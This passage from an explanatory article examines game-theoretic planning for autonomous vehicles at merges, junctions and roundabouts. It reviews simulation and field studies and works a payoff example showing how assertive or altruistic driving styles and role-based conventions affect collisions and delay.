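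The entangled version had the highest success rate in merging, over thousands of simulated episodes in which the other vehicles chose their actions at random. It also had the lowest average collision rate across merging and roundabouts. Much of its success in merging may come from merging whenever the game is undecided, because a vehicle that does this rarely gets stuck on the ramp, which counted as a failure. Essalmi and colleagues could test this by comparing it with a planner that simply merges in those cases.

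### A potential game on a test track

The field test by Fang and colleagues uses a potential game, in which one shared function tracks every vehicle's incentives. The vehicles send one another their positions and speeds, and the software looks for the actions that together maximise the function. The software gives more weight to vehicles that affect the others more, and it revises its estimate of each human driver's preferences when that driver acts unexpectedly.

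A potential game does not always have a single best equilibrium, although Fang and colleagues argue that it does and that this prevents deadlock. If two vehicles are in mirrored positions, the potential function has two equal peaks, one for each order in which they could go. The vehicles avoid deadlock because they all use the same function and the same data, so the function acts as a convention. In the running example, the merging vehicle would always go first.

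They simulated a junction without signals, with 100 trials for each proportion of autonomous vehicles. When all the vehicles were autonomous, none of the seven methods they compared produced a collision, whether or not it used a game. They attribute this to every vehicle following the same logic. In mixed traffic with 37.5 per cent autonomous vehicles, the potential-game method had collisions in 1 per cent of trials and the other methods in 5 to 23 per cent. The game-theoretic features therefore mattered most when some drivers were human, although the simulation assumed error-free messages.

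The tests with real vehicles took place at junctions and roundabouts, not merges. Each involved two or three real autonomous vehicles and several virtual ones with simulated or human drivers. In the case Fang and colleagues describe in most detail, a virtual vehicle unexpectedly kept accelerating, the software reclassified its driver as aggressive, and a real vehicle slowed to let it through. All the vehicles cleared the junction. The two runs show that the method can work on real vehicles, but they don't measure how much better it is than the commercial software, which deadlocked in a run with fewer vehicles and a different starting situation.

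### Pushing in and giving way

A company also has to decide how assertively its vehicles should drive. In The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025), a Waymo representative said that vehicles that are too passive become disruptive. The running example shows why a company might want assertive software. A vehicle known to always yield gets 0 because other drivers always go, while one known to always go gets 2 or 3, depending on its role, because they yield.

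The advantage shrinks as others do the same. Suppose each vehicle is the merging vehicle as often as the conflict vehicle, and its software either always goes (assertive) or always yields (cautious). Going first is then worth 2.5 on average. If a share h of vehicles are assertive, the expected payoff is 2.5(1 − h) − 10h for an assertive vehicle and −(1 − h) for a cautious one. The two are equal at h ≈ 0.26. A company gains by making its software more assertive below that share and more cautious above it.

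At the balance point, neither vehicle yields in 7 per cent of encounters, both yield in 55 per cent, and the average payoff is −0.74. These results are almost exactly those of the mixed equilibrium. Companies that each choose the best fixed style would therefore reach the worst outcome for everyone, even though no vehicle randomises.

Making some vehicles altruistic does not necessarily help. *When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (Wang, He and Li, 2026) models a weaving section, where an entry ramp is followed closely by an exit ramp. Through traffic in the lane nearest the ramps can stay there or move over to avoid conflicts with entering and exiting vehicles. Each human driver chooses the option with less delay, so fewer stay than would be best for traffic as a whole. The altruistic autonomous vehicles choose the option that minimises total delay.

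When a few altruistic vehicles stay in the lane, the added crowding makes the same number of human drivers move out. The total number staying, and so the total delay, doesn't change until the autonomous vehicles alone outnumber those that would have stayed anyway. In one numerical example, total delay began to fall only when about 60 per cent of vehicles were autonomous, and it reached its minimum at about 70 per cent. Between those points, the altruistic vehicles' own delays rose considerably. In another example, where the vehicles varied in their degree of altruism, the improvement required a higher share of autonomous vehicles, between about 75 and 80 per cent.

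The model describes traffic flow and doesn't include yielding between two vehicles. But a similar response is likely at a ramp, because if autonomous vehicles always give way, human drivers have a reason to stop giving way to them.

A convention that depends on the vehicle's role avoids both problems. Suppose the merging vehicle always goes first once it is ahead, and the conflict vehicle yields. A company whose software breaks this rule as the conflict vehicle gets −10 instead of 0, so no company gains by being more assertive than the others. In the running example, following the rule remains the merging vehicle's best choice as long as fewer than two in seven conflict vehicles break it. The opposite convention, in which the merging vehicle always waits, is equally stable, so companies or a regulator would still have to choose one.
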